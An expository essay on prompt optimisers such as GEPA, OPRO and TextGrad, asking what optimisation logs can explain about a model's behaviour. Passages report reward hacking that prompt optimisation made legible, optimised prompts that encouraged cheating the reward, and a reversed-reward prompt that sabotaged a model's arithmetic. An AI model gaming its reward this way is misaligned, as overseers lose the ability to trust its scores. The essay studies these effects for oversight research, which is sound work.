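# Interpretability claims for automatically optimised prompts

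## How prompt optimisers work and what record they leave

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for instructions that raise a language model's score on a task without changing the model's weights. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and its weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to text. The developer usually supplies a system prompt, which comes before the user's message and gives the job, the rules and the form of the answer. A shop that wants a model to sort its customers' emails can write a system prompt by hand, test it, and rewrite it to fix sorting mistakes. A prompt optimiser automates the rewriting, usually with the help of a second language model, and software stores each version with its score.

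Because the prompt versions consist of ordinary sentences, researchers and developers often call the systems interpretable. The word may refer to the instructions, the history of the search or the workings of the model that follows the instructions, and good evidence about one of these may not answer questions about the others.

The main alternative to optimising a prompt is to change the model's weights, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that earned a high reward. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for leaving the weights alone. Reinforcement learning typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts (complete, scored attempts at a task), a rollout may involve costly calls to outside tools, and developers often cannot retrain the best models. The paper's prompt optimiser,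 also called GEPA, raised the average score of the small open model Qwen3 8B on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reached 48.9 with 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, about six times as many as GEPA used on average. GRPO did better on the competition mathematics of AIME-2025, where it scored 38 and GEPA 32. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on other tasks and found that reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls before its results levelled off.

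### The optimisation loop in GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses two language models. One, the executor, performs the task using the prompt being improved. The other proposes new prompts and, together with the search procedure, makes up the optimiser. The developer supplies a seed prompt to start from, a set of example tasks, a scoring function that returns a number between 0 and 1, and a limit on the number of rollouts. GEPA splits the examples into a training part, from which the optimiser learns, and a validation part, whose scores determine which prompts it keeps.

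1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidate prompts. At the start the pool holds only the seed prompt.
2. The executor attempts a small batch of training tasks under the parent prompt. Agrawal and colleagues used batches of three.
3. The optimiser receives the parent prompt, the inputs, the executor's outputs and the scores. Some scoring functions also return feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message, and GEPA passes this on.
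4. The optimiser writes a new prompt.
5. The executor attempts the same batch again under the new prompt. If the average score does not rise, GEPA discards the new prompt. If it rises, the prompt joins the pool and the executor runs it on the validation examples.
6. GEPA chooses the next parent, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. The prompt with the highest average validation score is the result.

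To choose a parent, GEPA first finds the prompts with the top score on each validation example. From these, it drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier, which gives the method the second half of its name. GEPA then draws the next parent at random from the frontier, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of examples it tops.

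Suppose that, of four validation examples, prompt A solves the first three, prompt B solves only the fourth, and prompt C solves the first two. A dominates C, so GEPA drops C. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B has a lower average than C but stays because no other prompt solves the fourth example. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with this method, called Pareto selection, and 6.1 points when they always chose the best prompt so far. Pareto selection also shapes the record, which is a family tree with abandoned branches.

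The standard request to GEPA's optimiser is to read the attempts and the feedback, gather facts about the task and any strategy that generalises, and write new instructions. The optimiser is not asked to diagnose the failures or justify the edit. An optimisation log, the record of successive prompts with their scores and any reasons for the edits, can therefore be complete by GEPA's standards without containing any reasons.

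Agrawal and colleagues published part of such a log for a privacy task, in which a model must rewrite a user's query so that an outside model can help without learning who the user is. The short seed prompt scored 82.26. Candidate 2 scored 90.99 with about a page of rules, including one to generalise or omit locations, dates, names and web links. Candidate 4 scored 94.44 with many additions, including advice to mark invented characters as fictional. Candidate 5 scored 94.67 and included an instruction to replace names with role descriptions. Each version changed many rules at once from the one before, and each score is for the whole prompt.

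### What other optimisers record

Some optimisers work from a history that contains only earlier prompts and their scores. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which gives the optimiser a list of earlier prompts sorted by accuracy, along with a few examples of the task, and asks for a better prompt. In one run on grade-school mathematics problems, the best prompt was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", at 80.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for an empty prompt. An OPRO log ranks prompts by accuracy but contains no evidence about why telling a language model to take a deep breath should improve its arithmetic.

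Other optimisers produce written critiques. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such method, ProTeGi. One model call lists reasons why the current prompt could have led to a group of errors. A second call edits the prompt to address one of those reasons. A third paraphrases the edited prompt, and a selection step keeps the most promising candidates for the next round. The log therefore pairs each edit with a critique, but the paraphrases have no critique of their own. Pryzant and colleagues call the critiques "gradients", by analogy with the quantities that guide weight training.

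*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the analogy to systems with several components. When a prompt produces a prediction and the prediction is evaluated, a model first criticises the prediction using the evaluation, then criticises the prompt using that first criticism. A further call rewrites the prompt. The log holds a chain of criticisms running backwards from the result to the instruction. In one example, accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 77.8% to 91.9% after the optimiser added advice to list items and double-check the count.

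Token search optimises a prompt by replacing its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input. In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin and colleagues start from a row of placeholder tokens and use the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would most increase the probability of the correct label. The greedy coordinate gradient method, which *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) summarises, also ranks replacements by gradient, then tries them in the model and keeps the version with the lowest loss, a measure of error. Such methods need access to the network's internals, and their logs consist of token strings and numbers. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) discusses them alongside soft prompts, which are more common and are optimised by adjusting lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. Pryzant and colleagues describe the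 language of directly optimised prompts as incoherent, but *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) calls the tokens that its gradient-based method finds "interpretable". By that standard, any prompt made of vocabulary items is interpretable, whether or not they make sense together.

### An example log and five things to keep apart

The following log is invented. The shop from the opening example wants its emails sorted into three categories, and the optimiser gives a reason for each edit, as ProTeGi does. The validation set has 50 emails.

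| Round | Prompt | Stated reason | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Sort the email into refund, delivery or other. | None | 0.62 |
| 1 | Sort the email into refund, delivery or other. Choose refund only if the customer asks for money back. | The model treats every mention of money as a refund request. | 0.72 |
| 2 | As in round 1, plus: Treat damaged goods as delivery. | The model does not connect damage with shipping. | None (rejected on the small batch) |
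| 3 | As in round 1, plus: Answer with one word. | The model answers in full sentences, which the scorer marks as wrong. | 0.84 |

The final prompt is the three-sentence text from round 3. It is an exact and complete record of the instructions the executor receives.

The sequence of edits records how the search reached that text, including the sentence about damaged goods that it tried and dropped. The deployed executor receives only the final prompt.

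The stated reasons are the optimiser's written diagnoses of failures or justifications of edits. Some can be checked easily by looking at the outputs, such as a claim that the executor didn't answer in full sentences. The diagnosis in round 2 is harder to check because it concerns a connection that the executor supposedly fails to make. A reason may also fit the edit badly. In an example from Pryzant and colleagues, the executor misjudged a sarcastic comment about Muslims when using a prompt for detecting hate speech. According to the critique, the prompt wrongly assumed that hate speech is always explicit. The new prompt gave a general definition of hate speech and did not mention sarcasm or indirect language. Pryzant and colleagues conclude that the method had not used the critique properly. In another of their examples, the critique was that a prompt for detecting jailbreaks (attempts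 to get round a model's safeguards) focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the edit changed the task to detecting messages about child grooming.

The executor's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before an answer. For one email, it might write that the parcel was late but the customer wants money back, so the category is refund. Every email gets its own chain of thought, and none appears in the table. GEPA passes these chains of thought to the optimiser as evidence, which makes them easy to confuse with the optimiser's own remarks. The executor's text is about a single email, while the optimiser's remarks come from a separate model call and are about the weaknesses of a prompt.

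The executor's internal computation is the layer-by-layer arithmetic that turns the prompt and the email into an output. No column of the log describes it. GEPA, OPRO, ProTeGi and TextGrad can all operate on models that return only text, so the internal numbers never reach their logs. Token search computes gradients through the network, but only to rank replacement tokens. Explaining the computation itself would require a mechanistic explanation, which names the internal components that produce a behaviour and tests them by intervening on them.

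### What researchers have claimed

Published claims of interpretability refer to different items on this list. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the critiques "interpretable natural language criticism". Pryzant and colleagues write of demonstrating the interpretability of the optimisation process, but they also hope that automatic methods will yield "interpretable descriptions of a cognitive decision process". Such descriptions would go well beyond the log, because they would cover how a decision is made.

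In the GEPA paper, Agrawal and colleagues argue that the "interpretable nature of language" often makes it a "much richer learning medium" for language models than the bare numerical rewards of reinforcement learning. This is mainly a claim about the optimiser's own model, which can learn more from an error message than from a score of zero. They add that execution traces let practitioners follow a failure back to a decision in a particular component. Their benchmarks measure accuracy and rollouts, so they support the argument about learning but don't measure how well a person comes to understand the optimised system.

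Du, Sun and Snoek (2024) claim in *IPO* that their optimised prompts remain "human-understandable" and so facilitate "better transparency and oversight". The prompts are for CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". Earlier methods had replaced the words around the category name with soft prompts, which people could not read. IPO, short for interpretable prompt optimiser, instead has GPT-3.5 Turbo propose five prompts in words at each of 100 steps, and shows it the best 20 so far with their accuracy and loss.

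They also tested individual words. For a data set of flowers, the final prompt was "Identify the unique visual features of the … flower accurately", with the name of the flower in the gap. It scored 79.6% on categories not used in the search, 2.9 points above the standard "a photo of a …", and accuracy fell when they removed words. The wording therefore affects the score, but probably not in the way a reader would suppose. CLIP measures how closely a text matches an image and does not carry out instructions, so "accurately" cannot work as a request for care.

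*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretability to describe the history of edits. In its system, a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for changing and running code, improves another agent by editing its prompts, tools and control logic. One of the system's three design goals is "post-hoc interpretability", meaning that an analyst can fully recover the meaning of the optimisation trajectory afterwards. Software saves each change as a Git commit, a snapshot that shows which lines changed and when, and GPT-4.1 then labels the changes by type. The researchers used these labels to study how the coding agents search. They found that the agents attempted prompt changes more than half the time in every phase after the first, and that the variety of their edits dropped sharply after the first phase.

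A sensible-looking edit does not necessarily improve performance. In one optimisation trajectory on a mathematics benchmark, Ursekar and colleagues found a mixture of tool and prompt changes that "seem intuitively helpful". The validation score rose from 0.78 to 0.92, but the test score showed no such improvement and the training score fell.

A broader version of the claim covers agents that keep what they learn as text. Biddulph and Carroll distinguish weight-based knowledge, which training encodes in opaque parameters, from prompt-based knowledge, which is natural language in the model's input. The coding tools Claude Code and Codex rely heavily on prompt-based knowledge in the form of stored memories, skills and user preferences. Biddulph and Carroll consider interpretability a "significant, underdiscussed benefit" of such knowledge, especially when an automatic search wrote it. A LessWrong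 post on the same work, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, proposes the name "legible learning" for methods that store their training updates in a form people can read.

### The case for readability

The case for these claims starts from the fact that optimisation changes only the executor's prompt and leaves its weights frozen. Whatever the search added must therefore be in the prompt, and restoring the seed prompt removes it. Weight training gives no such guarantee, since an update may alter billions of numbers that have no individual meaning. The prompt also applies to every input, so a developer can read it before anyone uses the system. A chain of thought covers only one input, and Biddulph and Carroll point out that a model need not write down a strategy simple enough to carry out without intermediate steps.

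The LessWrong post goes further and suggests that, intuitively, "any strategy learned by GEPA must be stated in the optimized system prompt". This claim is less secure, because a prompt can change behaviour without describing the change. For example, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward so that it searched for prompts that lower the score while still setting out the task correctly. The prompt it found for AIME-2025 contained stray remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The prompt is in plain English throughout, but no sentence in it mentions this failure. The post's claim is safer where the optimiser has worked out a strategy and instructs the executor to follow it than where a phrase merely happens to score well.

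There is some evidence that optimised prompts are often of the safer sort, which give information about the task rather than exploit a quirk of one model. Prompts that GEPA developed entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Information about the task would probably carry over to a model from another family better than wording that exploited a quirk. Ursekar and colleagues found less consistent transfer, though their optimisers could change code as well as prompts. One set of edits to an agent for multi-step questions improved results with GPT-4.1 by 7 points but worsened them with Gemini 2.5 Flash by 6.

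In practice, a developer can compare two versions of a prompt, find a rule that should not be there, delete it and run the executor again without retraining. Biddulph and Carroll did this with prompts that openly described ways of cheating the reward, and the cheating became less frequent. With current logs, developers normally inspect prompts this way only after the search has produced the rule.

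## What a record of edits can and cannot explain

Whether a system with a readable, editable prompt counts as interpretable depends on the definition of "interpretable", which is not settled. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that the definitions in use described different properties. Lipton advises choosing one definition and then giving evidence that the system meets it. An optimisation log fits some of the usual definitions well and others poorly.

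### Definitions of interpretability and explanation

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's outputs without necessarily describing how the model produced them.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability. In Lipton's version, a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters to the output in a reasonable time. A small decision tree meets this standard, but a very long list of rules doesn't, even though each rule is readable. An executor with billions of weights also fails, and a readable prompt doesn't change that, because the prompt is only an input to the calculation.

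Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a looser test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, in which people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's decision. An optimised prompt might do well on this test. Someone who reads "Choose refund only if the customer asks for money back" can guess how the shop's executor will sort a complaint about a late parcel. The guess assumes that the executor applies the rule as a person would, and only tests with human readers can show how often such guesses are right.

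Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A reader can consider the meaning of each sentence in a prompt separately, which is probably what most people mean when they call a prompt interpretable. But reading the parts separately can mislead, even in simple models. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Likewise, a sentence in a prompt may help or harm depending on the sentences around it. In the shop's log, the rule about damaged goods failed when the optimiser added it to the round 1 prompt, but it might have helped if added to the seed.

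Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. GEPA has no such proof, because a language model writes its proposals and chance affects the choice of parents and batches. A log gives the full history of one run but no guarantee about the next. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but uses the same term for models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. An optimisation log doesn't meet that definition either, because it doesn't include the executor's calculations.

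Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

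Stated reasons in a log carry a similar risk. Lipton describes work by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions in a game and another put the strategy into words. The second model had learned from human players' explanations, so its own could sound right without describing how the first model chose. An optimiser that diagnoses an executor's mistakes is also explaining another model's behaviour, usually from text and scores alone. Whether its stated reason is true of the executor is a separate question from whether that reason influenced the edit. A diagnosis such as "The model does not connect damage with shipping" may be wrong and still have led the optimiser to write its next rule, or it may be correct and have had no influence on the edit.

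Reading the log more carefully won't settle either question. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, although the highlights never reflect how it decides. A developer might similarly work faster with a log of sensible reasons, whether or not the reasons are true.

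Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to systems that are supposed to be interpretable by design. They write that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". They also think no explanation of a complex model will be faithful on every input, and they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. A log could therefore be a good guide to how an executor handles formatting rules but a poor guide to how it handles sarcasm.

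A mechanistic explanation has to meet a more demanding standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions:

- **Model-level:** The explanation is about the neural network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign automated prompting, along with tools and sampling methods, to the wider system around the network, so an optimisation log is about the wrong object from the start.
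- **Ontic:** The explanation refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" fails, because there is no aether. The sentences of a prompt certainly exist, but a missing "connection" between damage and shipping may not correspond to anything in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** The explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but leaves out the steps. A log goes from prompt to output and omits everything in between.
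- **Falsifiable:** Evidence could show the explanation to be wrong. Many stated reasons meet this condition, and some are easy to check against the outputs.

Many entries in a log are closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call telic explanations, which account for a thing by its purpose. It is a telic explanation to say that the heart is there to pump blood, or that "Answer with one word" is there to stop the executor from replying in full sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard such explanations as worthless, but they reserve the word "mechanistic" for accounts whose intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer. They call that match explanatory faithfulness, and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

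### Why selection differs from computation

An optimisation log can explain why the search selected a prompt, but it cannot explain how the executor turns that prompt into an answer. This follows from the way the search works. Agrawal and colleagues write the output of a system as

y = Φ(x; Π, Θ)

where x is the task, Π the prompts and Θ the weights. The scoring function takes only the output y and some reference information, such as the correct answer, and the optimiser receives only text and scores. The weights therefore affect the search only through the text that the executor produces.

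Suppose two executors work differently internally but write the same text, including chains of thought, on every example in a run. If the optimiser and the random choices are also the same, the two logs will be identical, so nothing in a log can show which executor produced it. For example, one executor might classify an email as a refund request by working out what the customer wants, and the other by reacting to the phrase "money back". They could agree on all 50 of the shop's validation emails and still disagree on a later one that says "I don't want my money back, just a new lamp".

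Models that behave alike may not reason alike, just as two programs can sort every list correctly using different algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate their two kinds of faithfulness to allow for such cases. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness instead assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Even if that assumption is true, the log can't show that two models reason alike, because the assumption concerns everything the models would predict and the log covers only the examples in the run.

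Philosophers of biology have long debated a similar distinction. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, observes that someone could know everything about how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws and still wonder why they suit its surroundings so well. Natural selection helps to answer that question. But a complete history of which ancestors survived would not describe the muscles of the tongue.

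The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits, only why those traits are common in a population. He compared this to ordering dessert. A sweet tooth explains why a diner has dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. What a log can explain also depends on which alternative is being considered. GEPA's log can explain why the search kept a prompt rather than dropping it, because it records that the prompt scored higher than its parent on the batch. OPRO's log can explain why "Take a deep breath" outranked the other prompts in its run. Neither can explain why the search ended with one wording rather than an equally good one that the optimiser never proposed.

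Birch accepts the point about alternatives but rejects Sober's conclusion. Sober's argument depends on the assumption that a cause is relevant only if changing it alone would have produced the other outcome. Birch imagines a traveller who cannot get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and a strike in Paris. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone get the traveller to Paris, yet the leaves and the strike both help to explain the failure. By the same reasoning, selection against pale moths can help to explain why a particular moth is dark.

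If Birch is right, the history of a search can help explain a particular prompt, and even a particular answer. But it doesn't describe the mechanism, just as selection can help explain why a moth is dark without describing how the pigment forms. Birch's example also applies to the common practice of testing a prompt by deleting one sentence at a time. If a prompt contains both "Answer with one word" and "Write only the name of the category", deleting either one alone may change nothing, and a developer could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

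### Acceptance as evidence for a stated reason

A stated reason, such as a critique in ProTeGi or TextGrad, can influence which prompt the optimiser proposes. It isn't used after that, because the executor doesn't receive it and acceptance depends only on the prompt's score.

Acceptance is still some evidence for the reason, because a correct diagnosis should lead to a useful edit more often than a mistaken one. To see how much, suppose that 30% of an optimiser's reasons name the true cause of the failure. Suppose also that the search accepts 60% of the edits whose reason is right and 40% of those whose reason is wrong. Out of 100 edits, 30 have the right reason, and the search accepts 18 of these. The other 70 have the wrong reason, and the search accepts 28. That makes 46 accepted edits, of which 18 have the right reason:

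P(right | accepted) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

Acceptance has raised the chance that the reason is right from 30% to about 39%, so the reason is still probably wrong. The increase is small because the search accepts edits with right reasons only 1.5 times as often as those with wrong reasons. If it accepted only 10% of the edits with wrong reasons, the chance would be 72%. For the chance to reach 90%, the search would have to accept edits with right reasons 21 times as often as those with wrong reasons.

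An edit can succeed in several ways even if the reason given for it is wrong. One is luck, especially with batches as small as GEPA's. Suppose the executor has an even chance of solving each of three tasks on each attempt, and the edit has no effect. The scores before and after the edit would tie with probability 20/64, and the new prompt would come out ahead in half of the remaining cases, so GEPA would accept a useless edit about 34% of the time. Scoring on the validation examples makes the new prompt less likely to be chosen in the end, but the log still lists it as an improvement on its parent, and later prompts may descend from it.

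An edit may also work for a reason other than the one the optimiser recorded. In round 1 of the shop's log, the optimiser attributed the wrong refund labels to mentions of money. But the executor may have chosen refund too often because it comes first in the list of categories. The new rule about refunds would correct that too, so the score would rise either way.

When a system has several modules, each with its own prompt, the choice of which module to edit can mislead in the same way. GEPA goes through the modules in turn, so it picks one before the optimiser reflects on anything, although Agrawal and colleagues describe reflection as a way of assigning responsibility for a result to particular modules. An accepted edit to the search module, for example, shows that this module could be improved, but the main fault may lie elsewhere.

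GEPA logs a separate score for each validation example, which allows a better check than the average does. If the diagnosis in round 1 is right, the edit should mainly fix emails that mention money without asking for it back. If the order of the categories caused the errors, the improvement should extend to emails that don't mention money at all. Experiments that remove or replace the reasons can test their influence on the optimiser more directly.

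### The practical value of a prompt that people can edit

The best reply to these objections is that many people need to know what the system has learned and how to change it, which doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. The prompt is a real cause of the executor's behaviour, and a developer can delete an unwanted rule without knowing which parts of the network respond to it.

Biddulph and Carroll argue similarly that their approach doesn't depend on the executor's written reasoning being faithful, because the strategy is in the prompt. They treat mechanistic interpretability as a complement that examines the model's internals directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone making a crude intervention can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee a model's behaviour.

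Elicit's *Against RL*, an essay from a company that builds AI tools for research, extends the argument to learning in general. It argues that reinforcement learning uses a fixed, simple rule to turn each piece of data into a change in the weights. The essay instead favours "System 2 learning", in which a system deliberately considers which changes of belief the data justify. In its example, a product team whose new feature fails asks whether the design, the execution or the demand was at fault, and learns a great deal from one case, including which conclusions not to draw. The essay adds that a system can learn this way even if the models inside it stay fixed, and prompt optimisation fits that description. But GEPA deliberates only when it proposes a prompt. It keeps prompts according to their scores, a kind of selection that Elicit hopes to rely on less.

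The reply is strongest where the prompt contains information about the task. Agrawal and colleagues optimised a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The seed prompt for the second search only instructed the executor to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. The optimised prompt adds that the missing document often covers a broader or related subject. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the executor should search for something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". A reader can check this advice against the questions and documents without knowing anything about the executor, and could use it to write a better search program by hand.

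MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* proposes that when a model describes its own behaviour, the description and the behaviour should be causally linked in both directions. If training makes a medical model less inclined to defer to users' suggestions, its description of itself should change to match. If training instead makes the model say that it ignores such suggestions, its behaviour should change too. An optimised prompt has this link in only one direction. Editing the text can change the behaviour, but the text stays the same if the developer replaces the executor with a newer model that behaves differently.

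Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge further limits. A prompt need not mention anything the executor already does. In an early version of one of their tasks, the executor was supposed to criticise its own answers but rarely did so under any system prompt. Leaving out the criticism raised the reward, and the optimised prompts did not need to tell the executor to leave it out. Biddulph and Carroll also found rare prompts that encouraged reward hacking indirectly. Long prompts often contained instructions that had no effect on the reward, which made it hard to tell which ones mattered. The reply therefore holds for strategies that the search had to put into words, but a developer has to examine the executor's behaviour to find habits it already had.

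### Statutes and commit histories

Like a statute, an optimised prompt is public to those who have to deal with it, applies general rules to cases nobody has seen yet, and can have a bad clause removed, but its rules are applied differently. A judge has to give reasons, the losing side can appeal, and the decisions build up into a settled reading of the text. An executor has no such duty, and its reading may change with the next model. Courts in some countries also consult the debates behind a law to interpret an unclear clause, whereas the executor never receives the optimiser's reasons. A statute also works only through what people take it to mean, which may not be true of a prompt. One prompt that ruined GPT-5 Mini's arithmetic included stray remarks about honey and dolphins, which would not change a court's arithmetic.

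A software commit history is a closer match for the log, and VeRO uses one. Programmers can search the history for the change that introduced a fault and go back to the version before it. A commit message, like a stated reason for a prompt edit, can be wrong about why a change works even when the program passes its tests. But a programmer can trace a line of code step by step to its result because the programming language has a specification, whereas no specification determines what a sentence in a prompt will do. A commit history helps explain a program's behaviour largely because programmers can read the code it tracks, and for an executor the equivalent of that code is the weights.

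What a log could show therefore depends on what we want it to explain. In round 3 of the shop's log, for example, the optimiser added an instruction to answer with one word, and six more of the 50 emails counted as correct. The scorer marks full sentences as wrong, so the executor may have put all six in the right category before the edit. If so, the gain would tell us about the reward but not about how well the executor understands emails.

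| Subject | What the log could show | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Facts and rules that help on the examples, such as where to look for a missing document | Whether the rules hold for other examples, and which rules in a long prompt matter |
| Reward | Which changes in the output raise the score, including changes that nobody wanted | Whether a higher score means better work |
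| Optimiser | Which prompts it proposed, from which parents, and which ones the search kept | Whether the stated reasons led to the edits, and what another run would find |
| Executor | How its outputs and scores differed between prompts on the examples in the run | Which internal process produced the outputs, and which habits it has under every prompt |

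## Tests of whether a prompt's wording accounts for its effect

When the rule "Choose refund only if the customer asks for money back" raises the shop's score, one natural explanation is that the executor understood the rule and follows it. Reading the log can't confirm this, but experiments that change the words and measure the effect can test it. If a prompt works through its meaning, other prompts with the same meaning should work about as well, and prompts with a different meaning, or no meaning, should not. Researchers have found exceptions to both predictions.

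### Unreadable prompts that do the work of readable ones

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measured how similar the effects of two prompts are. The model first writes many responses to an original prompt, p\*. For each response, the researchers compare its probability under p\* with its probability under another prompt, p. The average logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

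d_KL(p\* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)]

Here d is a response, P(d | p) is the probability that the model gives that response to prompt p, and E is the average over responses to p\*. The divergence is zero only if every response is equally probable under both prompts. Suppose the shop's executor outputs "refund" with probability 0.8 and "delivery" with probability 0.2 under one prompt, and each with probability 0.5 under another. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. It can be much larger for long responses, because the differences add up over the tokens.

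Melamed and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions and looked for other prompts with a low divergence from them, using the open model Vicuna-7B. For comparison, GPT-4 read 100 responses to each instruction and guessed what the instruction had been. In the most successful version of the method, token search started from GPT-4's guess and replaced tokens to reduce the divergence. Two of the results show the pattern:

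| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess (divergence) | Garbled prompt (divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? (16.3) | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect (4.4) |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno (3.7) |

The garbled prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess for 92% of the instructions, but it was not an exact substitute. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response is about 80 times as probable under the original prompt as under the garbled one. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it saw only the responses and could not paraphrase the original. The experiment therefore shows that unreadable text can reproduce most of an instruction's effect, but not that readable text would do worse.

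Some recognisable words survive in the garbled prompts, such as "stars" and "aerate soil". To test whether these words alone account for the prompts' effect, the researchers replaced single tokens with a placeholder. This generally changed the model's responses more for the garbled prompts than for the originals, so the odd fragments seem to matter too.

The garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4, used as the judge, gave more than half of them the top rating on 13 of the 14 models tested, including Gemini Pro and GPT-4 itself. The transfer of GEPA's prompts between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that they work through the meaning a reader would find in them.

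Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that, under mild conditions, only the original prompt exactly reproduces its own distribution of responses, so in principle a prompt's effect can identify its wording. But optimisers work with limited samples and accept prompts that only approximately match, and there can be many of these. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) scored every possible prompt up to a given length for small networks that predict sequences of zeros and ones. Many different prompts scored nearly as well as the best one, and their number grew with the maximum length.

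The apparent meaning of a prompt is a weaker guide to its effect for soft prompts, which consist of numeric vectors rather than words. A common way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose own vector is nearest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *Prompt Waywardness* by training soft prompts for GPT-2. Each prompt had to solve a classification task, and its nearest tokens had to spell out a text chosen in advance. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks. Some were instructions for other tasks, and others were random sentences from the web and elsewhere.

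On four of the five tasks, the tokens nearest to the soft prompts matched the chosen text almost word for word. Accuracy was on average only 0.6% to 2.3% lower, in relative terms, than with unrestricted soft prompts. One soft prompt read as a line of code for keeping a number within limits, yet it sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment with 50.5% accuracy, which is normal for that task and model. Texts that correctly described the task did no better than irrelevant ones. The loss of accuracy was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2.

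Khashabi and colleagues explain that each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, so training can greatly change a soft prompt's effect without changing its nearest tokens. This is a strong objection to interpreting soft prompts through those tokens, but it doesn't apply directly to GEPA or OPRO, where the model that runs the prompt receives the same words that appear in the log. It is still an open question whether those words affect the model in the way their meaning suggests.

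### Similar instructions with different scores

The 2023 paper on OPRO gives one reason for doubt. Yang and colleagues tested three prompts with PaLM 2-L on grade-school mathematics problems. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. The test had 1,319 problems, so chance can't explain the 22-point gap between the first and third prompts.

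This version of PaLM 2-L was not trained to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues put each phrase at the start of the model's answer, so the model continued the text instead of responding to the phrase as an instruction. That may account for some of the variation. A wordier version of "step by step" scored 13 points below the short one with PaLM 2-L, but about 1 point above it with text-bison, which was trained to follow instructions.

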